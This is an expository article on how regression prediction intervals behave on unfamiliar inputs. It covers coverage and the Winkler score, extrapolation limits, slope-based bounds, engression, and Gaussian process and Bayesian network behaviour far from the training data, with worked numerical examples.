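# Prediction intervals on unfamiliar inputs: how regression models widen them, and how to tell whether they widen enough

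## What does a prediction interval promise?

Regression means predicting a number from other data, such as a house's price from its size or an engine's remaining life from its sensor readings. An analyst fits a model to training data, which are past inputs paired with measured values of the target, and then uses the model to predict the target for new inputs. Most traditional regression methods return a single number. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021) point out in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* that a single number cannot express how confident the model is. A prediction interval expresses that confidence by giving a lower and an upper bound, meant to contain a new observed value with a stated probability, for example 95%.

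People need that information most when the new input is unlike the old ones. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) gives the example of a power plant operator who schedules output for a heatwave hotter than any day in the plant's records. If the interval doesn't widen there, the operator gets no warning.

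A driver has timed a hundred drives to work, all starting at about eight in the morning. The drives averaged 15 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 2.55 minutes and a roughly bell-shaped scatter. A 95% prediction interval for tomorrow's drive then runs from about 10 to 20 minutes. A 95% confidence interval for the mean describes how well the driver knows the average drive time, and it runs from 14.5 to 15.5 minutes. After ten thousand drives, the confidence interval would shrink to about three seconds either side of the average. The prediction interval would still run from about 10 to 20 minutes, because knowing the average better doesn't reduce the scatter of single drives.

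### Coverage and width

The 95% is the interval's nominal level, the probability stated in advance. Coverage is the share of true values that actually fall inside their intervals, and it can differ from the nominal level. *SteelAgent* (2026), which describes a system for predicting the properties of steel, reports intervals for tensile strength with a nominal level of 90%. They covered 91.0% of the true values in the best case, but 37.6% when the test records came from a data source absent from training. The mean width (upper bound minus lower bound) varied only between 357 and 412 megapascals across the tests, so a user who saw only the widths would have had little sign that coverage had dropped.

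Infinitely wide intervals have 100% coverage but are useless, and zero-width intervals are almost never right, so coverage and width have to be judged together. Even then, good results on both can hide failures on the noisiest inputs. A method could return zero-width intervals for the noisiest 5% of inputs and generous ones for the rest. Its coverage would be close to 95%, and its average width might look excellent because the inputs it skipped are the ones that need wide intervals.

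The Winkler score closes the loophole by adding a penalty that grows with the size of a miss. For an interval from l to u with nominal level 1 − α, and a true value y, the score is

u − l, if y lies inside the interval;

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer bound), if y lies outside.

A lower score is better. At the 95% level, α is 0.05, so the penalty factor is 40. The driver's interval from 10 to 20 minutes scores 10 if the drive takes 15 minutes and 10 + 40 × 2 = 90 if it takes 22.

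The factor 2/α ensures that the interval with the best average score leaves 2.5% of drives on each side. Suppose the driver raises the upper bound by one second. That adds one second of width every day and cuts the penalty by 40 seconds on each day when the drive overshoots the bound. The two effects cancel out on average when overshoots happen on one day in 40, or 2.5% of days. The same holds at the lower bound. For the driver's bell-shaped scatter, the long-run averages are as follows.

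| Interval (minutes) | Coverage | Width | Average Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 to 17.5 | 67% | 5 | 22.7 |
| 10 to 20 | 95% | 10 | 11.9 |
| 5 to 25 | 99.99% | 20 | 20.0 |

However, coverage and the Winkler score both require the true value to calculate, so only width can be computed at an input where nobody has measured the target.

### On average, or at this input?

Coverage is an average over inputs, so intervals can reach 95% coverage overall and still fail for some groups. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of all patients but for none of those under 25. If the under-25s make up 4% of the clinic's patients, this happens when the ranges are right for 99% of everyone else.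 A patient wants pointwise coverage, which means a 95% chance that the range is right at that patient's own input.

Without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee this. Suppose the input varies continuously, so the training data almost never contain the exact value x. Take a region around x so small that every training input almost certainly falls outside it, and two data distributions that are identical except inside that region, where the second has targets a million units higher. The training data look the same under both distributions, so the method returns the same interval. For the guarantee to hold under both, that interval must extend far enough to include the higher targets. The same argument works for any larger number, so the interval must be infinitely wide.

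Barber and colleagues restate the formal version, which they credit to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman. A method that guarantees pointwise coverage for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected width at almost every such input. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) repeats the result for continuous inputs, where only trivial prediction sets meet the guarantee. One trivial method randomly returns the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set the other 5%, which gives exactly 95% coverage at every input.

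A weaker guarantee would apply to every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. One can meet it by making the intervals wide enough for 99.5% coverage on average, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better.

These theorems concern guarantees that hold for any data distribution. If the relation between input and target changes smoothly, a method can use data from neighbouring inputs, and pointwise coverage becomes achievable as the data grow. This doesn't help with an unfamiliar input, which has few or no neighbours. In practice, researchers often settle for checking coverage group by group. Lawal and colleagues, for instance, report the lowest coverage of any group alongside the average.

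### Two sources of uncertainty

The width of a prediction interval is usually explained by two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the scatter of the target at a given input, such as the variation in travel time that traffic lights cause on the same route. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation between input and target. More data can reduce only the epistemic part.

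Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, give a recipe for combining them that many later methods share. Take several plausible versions of the model, each of which fits the training data and outputs both a prediction and a noise variance. Then

total variance = average of the noise variances + variance of the predictions across versions.

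The first term is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. When the driver leaves at eight in the morning, the noise variance is about 6.5. If two plausible models both predict 15 minutes, the epistemic term is zero, the total variance is 6.5, and the usual Gaussian interval (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations) runs from 10 to 20 minutes. The driver has never left at five in the morning. If one model predicts 9 minutes for that trip and the other predicts 21, the variance of their predictions is 36, the total is 42.5, and the interval runs from about 2 to 28 minutes.

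Because the variances add, rather than the standard deviations, mild disagreement between the models barely widens the interval when noise is large. If the two models had predicted 14 and 16 minutes, the interval would have grown from 10 minutes wide to only 10.7.

The recipe also suggests that widening on unfamiliar inputs has to come from epistemic uncertainty. The model learns its noise estimate from the training data, and nothing corrects that estimate where there are no data. Kendall and Gal conclude that epistemic uncertainty can identify inputs unlike the training data, but aleatoric (noise) uncertainty alone cannot.

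In practice the division is less clear. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) criticizes researchers' inconsistent use of the two terms. "Aleatoric", for example, sometimes means the scatter in the data and sometimes the uncertainty that more data would not remove. Estimates of each kind can also partly reflect the other. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) cites experiments with classifiers in which aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones did. The addition formula is still valid arithmetic, but a given program's two numbers may not measure what their labels suggest.

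Whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on how the data is collected, which matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which the target depends on a hidden yes-or-no fact. There is no noise, so the uncertainty isn't aleatoric. No amount of data from the usual distribution reveals the fact, but a single observation obtained in a different way settles it. Similarly, the driver would learn little about traveling at five o'clock from another thousand drives at eight, but a lot from one early start.

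### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The training support is the region of input space that the training data came from. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is very unlikely under the training distribution or lies outside the support. This definition covers several situations that call for different responses.

The mildest kind of unfamiliar input lies in a region where training data are sparse. For example, the driver may have left at nine o'clock only three times. If most new inputs fall in such a region but the relation between input and target stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. Lawal and colleagues build a version in which the training and test data span the same range of a variable such as air temperature, but most test data lie towards the hot end, where there are few training examples.

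A gap is an empty region between clusters of training data. The driver who leaves at eight on weekdays and at noon on Saturdays has a gap in the data at ten. Gaps are easy to overlook when there are many inputs, because a combination can be new even when each part is familiar. For example, the data may include many rainy drives and many Saturday drives but no drives on a rainy Saturday.

Extrapolation means predicting outside the training support. The plainest case is an input beyond the range of the training data. Lawal and colleagues train on concrete up to 28 days old and test on older concrete. For a power plant, they train on the coolest three quarters of its hours and test on the hottest quarter.

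Conditional shift is a harder problem, because the relation between input and target changes while the inputs may look ordinary. If roadworks close a lane, the driver still leaves at eight, but the drive now takes 25 minutes, which is outside the interval every day. Lawal and colleagues use data from an air-quality sensor on an Italian street, training on readings from before 1 December 2004 and testing on readings from after it. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the range of the earlier ones, but winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed what a given reading meant. In a case like this, a method that widens its intervals with distance from the training data would widen them very little.

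### What the data leave open

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) states formally that the training distribution defines the target's distribution at an input only if that input is inside the support. Outside the support, the target's mean and quantiles, including the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles that would bound a 95% interval, can take any value without contradicting the training distribution, so even an infinite training set would not determine them.

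*Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) separates the cases by what is needed to get an answer. If an exact input recurs often, the observations are enough by themselves. If an input lies inside the support but never recurs exactly, which is normal for continuous inputs, it is enough to assume that the target's distribution changes continuously, because there are observations arbitrarily close by. Outside the support, an answer requires an assumption that the observations cannot verify. A gap in the support also belongs in this last group, but data on both sides make an assumption such as smoothness much more informative there than beyond the edge.

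*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) includes a pair of curves that show how bad this can get. The functions x² and 4^(x − 1) are nearly the same between x = 1 and x = 2. Both equal 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and at x = 1.5 they equal 2.25 and 2. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x − 1) is 262,144.

More data between 1 and 2 could distinguish these two curves. Aguilar and colleagues prove an upper limit on how reliably any test can pick the true curve, which depends on the number of observations, the noise and the typical distance between the curves. At the noise level they use, the limit is about 93% with ten observations and above 99% with forty. But this rules out only one alternative. For any fixed amount of noisy data, infinitely many other curves match the true one even more closely on the training range and differ from it outside. Cross-validation,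 the standard practice of testing a model on held-out parts of the training data, is subject to the same limit because those parts come from the same range.

Outside the training support, it is unclear what conditional shift means. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual measure of how far the relation between inputs and outputs has changed is ill-defined where the training and test supports don't overlap, because the old relation has no determinate value there to compare with the new one.

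At x = 10, a 95% interval from 90 to 110 is fine for modest noise if the truth is the square, but it misses by more than 262,000 if the truth is the exponential. An interval wide enough for both would be useless for most purposes, and a third curve through the same data could still fall outside it. Lawal and colleagues accordingly treat coverage under extrapolation as impossible to guarantee from the training data alone, even with conformal prediction, whose guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones used to set the width. Any finite interval beyond the training data depends on an assumption about how the relation continues, such as a limit on its slope or a known physical law, and can be no more trustworthy than that assumption.

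## Should intervals widen away from the data, and how fast?

In linear regression, prediction intervals widen steadily with distance from the average training input. The analyst assumes that the target follows a straight line plus bell-shaped noise with the same spread everywhere. The 95% interval at a new input x is then the fitted line plus or minus

t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Sxx).

n is the number of training points, x̄ is the mean of their inputs, Sxx is the sum of the inputs' squared distances from x̄, and s is the estimated standard deviation of the noise. The multiplier t is slightly larger than the usual 1.96 because s is an estimate. Under the root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new observation, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. An error in the slope tilts the line about its value at x̄, so the resulting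 prediction error grows with distance from x̄.

With 25 training points whose inputs are spread evenly between about 0 and 10 (mean 5, Sxx = 200), s = 2 and t = 2.069, the half-width at x = 5 is 2.069 × 2 × √1.04, or about 4.2. It grows to 5.1 at x = 15 and 12.4 at x = 45. With 2,500 points spread over the same range, the half-width at x = 45 would be only 4.1, compared with 3.9 at the centre. If the relation really is a line, enough data from any range determine it everywhere, and the interval barely widens.

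The formula has no term for the possibility that the relation isn't a line. Suppose the analyst fits a parabola to the same 25 points and again estimates the noise at 2. The half-widths are then as follows.

| Input | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 11.9 |
| 45 | 12.4 | 185 |

The two models are nearly interchangeable in the middle of the data but differ by a factor of 15 at x = 45, and the 25 points may not settle which is right. If the truth is a line plus 0.02 × (x − 5)², the bend moves the target by at most 0.3 from the best straight line inside the training range, which is small next to noise of 2. At x = 45 it moves the target by about 32, so the interval of plus or minus 12.4 almost never contains the true value. Collecting 2,500 points and still fitting a line would make this worse, because the interval would shrink to plus or minus 4.1 around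 a prediction that is still off by 32.

Pfister and Bühlmann simulate two data sets that a straight line fits about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 and 0.30. One comes from a linear relation and the other from a curved one. The line extrapolates well only for the linear relation, and this difference can't be predicted from the quality of the fit.

### How wide is wide enough?

Researchers have several other standards for the right width, and each suits some circumstances better than others.

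Widening in proportion to distance makes sense when something limits how steeply the target can change. In *Engression*, Shen and Meinshausen (2023) define the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions as the most that two members can differ within a given distance of the training support if they agree everywhere on the support. It is zero for straight lines and 2L times the distance for functions whose slope stays between −L and L. If the average drive time changes by at most 4 minutes per hour of departure time, a driver who knows that it is 15 minutes at 8 a.m. can place it between 3 and 27 minutes at 5 a.m. For functions that only have to keep rising, the extrapolation uncertainty is infinite, because such a function can rise by any amount just past the last training point.

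When there are many inputs, distance from the data is a poor guide to how much an interval should widen. Pfister and Bühlmann point out that if the target depends on only one input, moving far along any other adds no uncertainty. De Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023) call straight-line distance generally irrelevant for problems with many inputs in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*. Researchers who rely on distance usually have to find a better measure of it first.

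An interval could also widen, then level off at the width the analyst would have given before seeing any data. This suits a target with a known and stable range. A driver who knows that nearly every commute in the city takes between 5 and 60 minutes has no reason to give a wider range for an unfamiliar route. Gaussian processes, a family of Bayesian models covered in the next section, behave this way with commonly used settings. But the plateau is reliable only if the analyst's prior knowledge is. Someone who has seen x² only between x = 1 and x = 2, where it runs from 1 to 4, might set a plateau a few units wide and miss the value of 100 at x = 10.

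De Mathelin and colleagues propose that the uncertainty at an input should reflect how much predictions vary across all the functions in the model class that fit the training data acceptably well. They also distinguish between the uncertainty caused by having few training points and the uncertainty caused by having none in a region. Under their proposal, uncertainty grows with distance from the data if the functions' slopes are limited, and levels off if their values are limited.

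The width of the interval depends on which hypotheses the analyst allows. De Mathelin and colleagues show this with MaxWEnt, which trains a network to represent as many hypotheses that fit the training data as possible. Uncertainty rises sharply just outside the training data if the function may change at any rate, and more gradually if its slope is limited. Finding every network that fits the data is also computationally infeasible, so any real method works with a sample, which may be too uniform without anyone noticing. In their one-dimensional regression example, four methods gave almost the same uncertainty inside the training range and so scored about equally on held-out data from that range, even though their uncertainties were very different outside it.

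Another standard is to state an assumption and widen the intervals only as far as it requires, so that people who know the subject can argue about the assumption. An engineer may be confident that concrete keeps gaining strength as it cures, but have no opinion about whether the weights of a neural network are diverse enough.

Finally, instead of widening the interval, a model could issue a separate warning or abstain. A user learns little more from a half-width of 185 than that there are no data nearby, and a plain warning would be clearer. Buriticá and Engelke (2024), in *Progression*, report that insurance and fire-risk modellers often either exclude inputs outside the training range or hold the prediction constant beyond it. Some versions of conformal prediction abstain by returning an infinite interval. But many users have to act anyway. The power plant operator in a record heatwave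 must schedule some level of output, and "unknown" doesn't help them choose between a small reserve and a large one.

### A correct interval that doesn't widen

Correct statistical reasoning does not guarantee that intervals widen away from the data. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) show this with a thought experiment in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* Suppose there are only two hypotheses, g and h, which give different values at every input, and g generates the data. Once the data have ruled out h, no uncertainty about the function remains at any input, however far away.

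For example, let g(x) = x and h(x) = x + 5, with noise of standard deviation 1 and even odds between g and h at the start. After a single observation exactly on g, the odds are about 270,000 to one in favour of g. From then on, the 95% interval is 3.9 wide at both x = 1 and x = 1,000,000, and it covers 95% of new observations at both. Doubling the width at x = 1,000,000 would worsen the average Winkler score, just as doubling the width of the driver's correct interval raised it from 11.9 to 20.0.

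So Bayesian inference doesn't automatically widen intervals on unfamiliar inputs. Bayes' rule only shifts weight between hypotheses according to how well they predicted the data. Lasting uncertainty about the function requires hypotheses that agree where the data are and disagree elsewhere. If g and h were identical between 0 and 10 and diverged after that, no amount of data from that range would change the odds between them, so the uncertainty at x = 45 would remain.

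Narrow intervals far from the data may still be unsafe in practice. The interval at x = 1,000,000 is right only because the true function was one of the two considered. If a third function had generated the data, the same calculation could have produced an equally narrow interval in the wrong place, and analysts can seldom list the possible functions so confidently. The argument also doesn't rule out Bayesian methods that widen their intervals. Henning and colleagues present one kind of Gaussian process as a success, but they dispute the belief that Bayesian neural networks must behave the same way. They add that there is no universal mathematical definition of an out-of-distribution input.

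### Bounds from the slopes in the data

Pfister and Bühlmann replace the list of hypotheses with the single condition that the function behaves no more extremely outside the training data than inside it.

The method starts at an anchor, an input inside the training support where the analyst knows the function's value. The function's value at a new input equals its value at the anchor plus the average slope between the two inputs times the distance, and only that slope is unknown. Under the condition, slopes everywhere stay between the smallest and largest slopes inside the support, so substituting these two extremes gives a lower and an upper bound. Every anchor gives a valid pair of bounds, and the method keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound.

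Suppose the slopes inside the data lie between 1 and 3, and the function equals 2 at the right-hand edge, x = 1. At x = 3, two units further on, the function must lie between 2 + 1 × 2 = 4 and 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. At x = 5, it must lie between 6 and 14. Anchors further inside the data give looser bounds. For example, if the function equals 0 at x = 0, that anchor allows values from 3 to 9 at x = 3.

The bounds differ by the distance from the data times the difference between the largest and smallest slopes. If the slope is constant within the data, the bounds coincide and the interval doesn't widen, as in linear regression with unlimited data. The bounds can also coincide across a gap in the data. If the data resume at x = 3 and the function equals 8 there, it must have climbed at the maximum slope throughout the gap, so its value at x = 2 is exactly 5.

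A prediction interval must also include the scatter. Pfister and Bühlmann therefore apply the lower bound to the curve of 2.5% quantiles and the upper bound to the curve of 97.5% quantiles. If those curves equal 1 and 3 at the edge and have slopes between 1 and 3, the interval runs from 3 to 9 at x = 3 and from 5 to 15 at x = 5. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that coverage is at least 95% at every input, inside the support or outside it, if both curves satisfy the condition. When the analyst must estimate the curves, the guarantee holds in the limit of a large sample. They also prove that functions satisfying the condition come arbitrarily close to each bound, so narrower bounds would need a stronger assumption.

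The analyst can apply the condition to curvature (the second derivative) instead of slope, and the choice greatly affects the bounds. The earlier curves, x² and 4^(x − 1), nearly coincide between 1 and 2. If the analyst knows each of them perfectly on that range, the bounds at x = 10 are as follows.

| True curve | True value at x = 10 | Bounds from slopes | Bounds from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
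| x² | 100 | 20 to 36 | exactly 100 |
| 4^(x − 1) | 262,144 | 15 to 48 | 110 to 294 |

The function x² satisfies the curvature condition because its curvature is the same everywhere, so the extrapolation is exact. It violates the slope condition because it keeps getting steeper. The exponential violates both conditions and every higher-order version, since all its derivatives keep growing. Pfister and Bühlmann accept that the condition cannot be checked.

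They first tested the method on simulated functions built to satisfy the slope condition. Each simulation had 100 to 1,600 training points and two or eight inputs, with a quarter of each input's range missing from training. When they estimated the function with random forests, support vector regression or neural networks, the estimated bounds approached the true ones as the number of training points grew. The bounds from linear regression did not, because a line can't follow the bends in the functions. In 22 of the 50 data sets with 1,600 points and two inputs, the slope condition determined the function outside the support.

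The bounds can also help flag unreliable predictions. Pfister and Bühlmann compute a score by dividing the gap between the upper and lower bounds by the standard deviation of the model's errors inside the data. A score above 1 means that uncertainty about the function exceeds the ordinary noise. They compared this score with the distance to the nearest training point, on test points half of which lay inside the support. Errors rose sharply after the first 50% of points when ranked by distance, but stayed low for about the first 75% when ranked by score, so the score could also be used to find many points outside the support where the prediction was still good.

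Pfister and Bühlmann tested intervals with a nominal level of 80% on two real data sets. One task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the other was to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from sex and body measurements. They sorted the trees by crown area and the abalone by length, split each data set into eight groups, and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard intervals from quantile forests and quantile networks, with and without a conformal correction, had good coverage on random splits but too little on some of the sorted ones. Adding the slope bounds prevented the undercoverage but made the intervals somewhat too wide.

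This suggests that the condition was reasonable for these two data sets, though wide intervals can cover well even when the condition fails. The test is also milder than it sounds, because six of the eight groups in each data set have training data on both sides and only two lie beyond the edge of the training data.

### Noise that reaches past the edge

Most regression models add noise to the output, so the target is g(X) plus noise. Shen and Meinshausen instead assume that noise is added to the input, so the target is g(X + noise). They call this a pre-additive noise model. For example, a driver might write down eight o'clock as the departure time but actually leave at 7:55 or 8:05, and the traffic depends on the actual time.

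The difference matters at the edge of the data. Suppose the training inputs run from 1 to 2 and the noise runs from −1 to 1. If the noise is added after applying g, the targets at X = 2 scatter around g(2) and carry no information about g(3). If it is added to X before applying g, some of the targets recorded at X = 2 are values of g at 2.5 or 3.

The analyst can't observe the noise, so they have to work out which targets those are. Suppose g is either x² or 4^(x − 1), both of which rise throughout the relevant range. Under either curve, the largest noise produces the highest target at X = 1, which is 4. The middle target at X = 2, where the noise is zero, is also 4. The largest noise must therefore add exactly one unit to the input, so the highest target at X = 2 is g(3). That value is 9 for x² and 16 for 4^(x − 1), which makes it easy to tell apart two curves that nearly coincide inside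 the training range.

This requires fitting the whole distribution of the target at each input. Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses a neural network that takes an input and some random numbers and produces a simulated target. Training minimises the average distance between simulated and real targets minus half the average distance between two simulated targets. The subtraction keeps the simulations from collapsing to a single value, and the total is lowest when the simulated distribution matches the real one. Shen and Meinshausen show that fitting only the mean or a single quantile loses the advantage, even with the same noise model.

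If the noise model is right and g always rises or always falls, engression provably recovers g up to the edge of the support plus the largest noise value, which is x = 3 in the example. More noise therefore lets it extrapolate further. The guarantee for prediction intervals ends sooner. If the noise is uniform between −1 and 1, its 97.5% quantile is 0.95, so the upper bound of a 95% interval at x is g(x + 0.95). Since the data determine g only up to 3, they determine that bound only up to x = 2.05, although they determine the median up to x = 3. Unbounded noise removes the limit in theory, but any finite sample has a largest noise value. Past these points, nothing in the method forces the interval to widen, because the interval comes from a single fitted distribution.

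The evidence is strongest for point predictions. Shen and Meinshausen took pairs of variables from fields such as climate science, biology and public health, and split each data set at a chosen value of the input, training on one side and testing on the other. They predicted nearly every pair in both directions, which gave 590 combinations of data set, direction and split. With settings chosen by cross-validation, engression's squared error exceeded the best method's by more than 30% in 12% of the combinations, compared with 34% for linear regression, 41% for a neural network trained on squared error and 62% for quantile regression forests. The noise assumption can hold exactly in both directions only if the relation is linear, so engression evidently tolerates some violation of it.

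They report results for 95% prediction intervals on three data sets. On training data, engression and most of the other methods covered about 95% of the targets. Outside the training range, only engression kept good coverage, while linear quantile regression, quantile regression forests and ordinary linear regression fell well below 95%. In one data set, from a climate model, the relation between radiation and global temperature bends inside the training range and straightens outside it, so the best-fitting line through the training data slopes in the wrong direction. The engression intervals do not account for estimation error from a finite sample, and three data sets are too few to show how often engression would keep good coverage outside the training range.

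Engression loses its advantage when noise is added after the function is applied. Shen and Meinshausen analyse an extreme case in which training inputs take only two values and the truth is a parabola plus noise. As the data grow, the fitted curve tends towards a straight line. This happens because noise added at the end has the same spread at every input, which matches a straight line, whereas noise passed through a curved function would have a spread that varies. If the truth is x + x² and the inputs are 1 and 2, the fit approaches 4x − 2, which gives 38 at x = 10 instead of 110. The interval there is no wider than at the training inputs, so it misses badly. Shen and Meinshausen regard the line as a useful fallback because ordinary regression with a parabola would have no unique answer. That argument is reasonable for the prediction but not for the interval.

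The opposite mistake is also possible. If a sensor becomes less precise at high readings, the scatter grows for a reason unrelated to the shape of g, and engression could wrongly fit that growth as curvature. Many real data sets probably have noise added both before and after g is applied. Shen and Meinshausen give an example in which extrapolation is still possible with both, and *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) builds a new class of models on that combination.

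Pre-additive noise may also help with unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) considers data in which only one input varies at a time, as when researchers test each of two drugs alone. Under its model, such data determine the target's distribution for every combination of values within each input's observed range. This is not true of the usual models, which add noise at the end.

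Buriticá and Engelke ran an independent test of engression on three curves with noise added to the output, the setting that should suit it least. With 1,000 training points, engression did about as well as their own method, progression, although it seemed to underestimate the slope of a cubic curve. Both did better than random forests, which predict a constant outside the training range.

Progression makes another assumption, taken from the statistics of extreme events. It rescales the input and the target to follow the same standard distribution, and assumes that for extreme inputs, the median of the rescaled target is close to a linear function of the rescaled input. Buriticá and Engelke prove that this holds for many models, including some with noise added to the function's input and some with noise added to its output.

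Progression also changes what counts as unfamiliar. The slope bounds and engression both define extrapolation relative to a bounded training support. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) suggests that this definition may be too restrictive in practice, because flexible methods already struggle where data are sparse inside the support. Progression measures extrapolation from the observed sample, so a record heatwave counts as extrapolation even if the temperature was always possible. Its guarantee covers only the median, so a prediction interval requires a further assumption about the scatter.

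## How do Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks behave far from the data?

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. An analyst specifies one by choosing a mean function, usually zero everywhere, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the values at two inputs have a high covariance, an observation at one greatly reduces the uncertainty at the other.

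After training on inputs X, the variance of the function at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here k(x, x) is the variance at the new input x before any data, K holds the covariances among the training inputs, k(x, X) holds the covariances between the new input and the training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The subtracted term is the reduction in variance due to the data, and it is zero if the new input has no covariance with any training input. For a prediction interval, the analyst adds σ² for the scatter of the new observation and takes the usual Gaussian interval around the predicted mean.

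The training targets don't appear in this formula, so with a fixed kernel and noise variance, a surprising measurement shifts the prediction but leaves the width of every interval unchanged. The widening depends only on the kernel, the noise variance and where the analyst has taken measurements.

The best-known kernel is the squared exponential, A² exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs, A is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the length-scale, which sets how quickly the covariance falls with distance. After one noise-free observation, the function's standard deviation at distance d from the observed input is A√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)).

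| Distance | A = 1, ℓ = 1 | A = 1, ℓ = 5 | A = 5, ℓ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 1.92 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 4.95 |

With A = 1 and a length-scale of ℓ = 1, the standard deviation at distance 2 is 0.99, almost at its plateau. Increasing ℓ to 5 reduces the standard deviation at that distance to 0.38.

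Analysts often choose A and ℓ by evidence maximisation, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes as picking the values that make the training data most probable. The training data can constrain this choice very weakly. Functions drawn with A = 1 and ℓ = 1 have the same typical slope as functions drawn with A = 5 and ℓ = 5, so they look much alike over a training range 0.5 wide. They differ mainly in how far their overall level lies from zero, and a single data set contains only one example of that level. Far from the data, however, the predictive standard deviation levels off at 1 with the first kernel and at 5 with the second.

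Other kernels don't produce a plateau. A linear kernel reproduces Bayesian linear regression, in which the standard deviation keeps growing in proportion to distance. With a periodic kernel, the uncertainty falls back to zero one period away from a noise-free observation. If the driver assumed a strict 24-hour cycle, one exact measurement at eight o'clock today would leave no uncertainty about the drive time at eight o'clock a year from now.

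Henning and colleagues explain why the squared exponential kernel is suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs. Its prior variance is the same everywhere, and the term subtracted from it resembles a kernel density estimate, which estimates how common training inputs are around a point. Uncertainty therefore starts high everywhere and falls only near data. Several other traditional kernels they tried did not behave this way.

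### Intervals that narrow away from the data

Exact Gaussian processes take a lot of computation when the training set is large, because they require inverting a matrix with a row for every training point. The relevance vector machine, a related model that takes less computation, narrows its intervals away from the data.

The relevance vector machine, which Tipping introduced in 2001, usually represents the function as a sum of bumps centred on training inputs, each with an uncertain height. Training removes most of the bumps, which makes prediction fast. But far from the remaining bumps, every function in the model is close to zero, so the functions barely differ there and the prediction interval reflects only the noise. In *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005) analyse this failure and repair it by adding one more bump at prediction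 time, centred on the new input. Distant training data can't determine the height of that bump, so the interval widens.

Suppose there is one training point, the noise variance is 0.1, and every bump has a length-scale of 1 and a prior height variance of 1. The 95% half-widths are then as follows, with a squared-exponential Gaussian process for comparison.

| Distance from the training point | Relevance vector machine | With the added bump | Gaussian process |
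|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 2.06 | 2.06 |

The three methods are almost indistinguishable at the training point, so checking intervals there would not reveal the problem.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela assumed that the height of the extra bump has the same variance as the observed targets. They didn't estimate this variance with the usual procedure because it would often delete the bump, since a bump far from the data does nothing to explain the data.

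On the Boston house-price data, the repair left squared error about the same but improved the average negative log density (a score of the whole predicted distribution; lower is better) from 0.469 to 0.408. A full Gaussian process reached 0.219. The three methods ranked the same on a robot-arm data set. Both tests used ordinary held-out data, so they are evidence that the repair improves the predicted distributions in general, but they do not measure coverage far from the training data. The repair gives up the method's main advantage, since each prediction now needs the whole training set. *Quadruply Stochastic Gaussian Processes* (2020) applies the same idea to a large-scale approximation and proves that the variance returns to its prior value far from the data.

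### The prior hidden in a network's weights

A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the network's weights. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data. To get an interval, the analyst draws many sets of weights from the posterior and runs the new input through the network with each set. Kendall and Gal's formula then adds the average noise variance to the variance of the predictions.

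Every set of weights defines a function, so a prior on weights is also a prior on functions, though few analysts examine it. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) point out the effect of a seemingly harmless choice, an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1 on every weight. In a network with four hidden layers of 50 units, this prior gives the output a standard deviation of about 1,000 at the origin, whereas analysts normally rescale the data to a standard deviation of 1. The variance grows because each layer sums 50 signals from the previous one. Dividing each weight's prior variance by the number of incoming signals prevents this.

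With that scaling, the network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, and its kernel depends on the type of unit. The most common type, the ReLU, leaves positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero for all others. Researchers can compute the infinite network's exact posterior, so they can study what the prior implies without approximation error.

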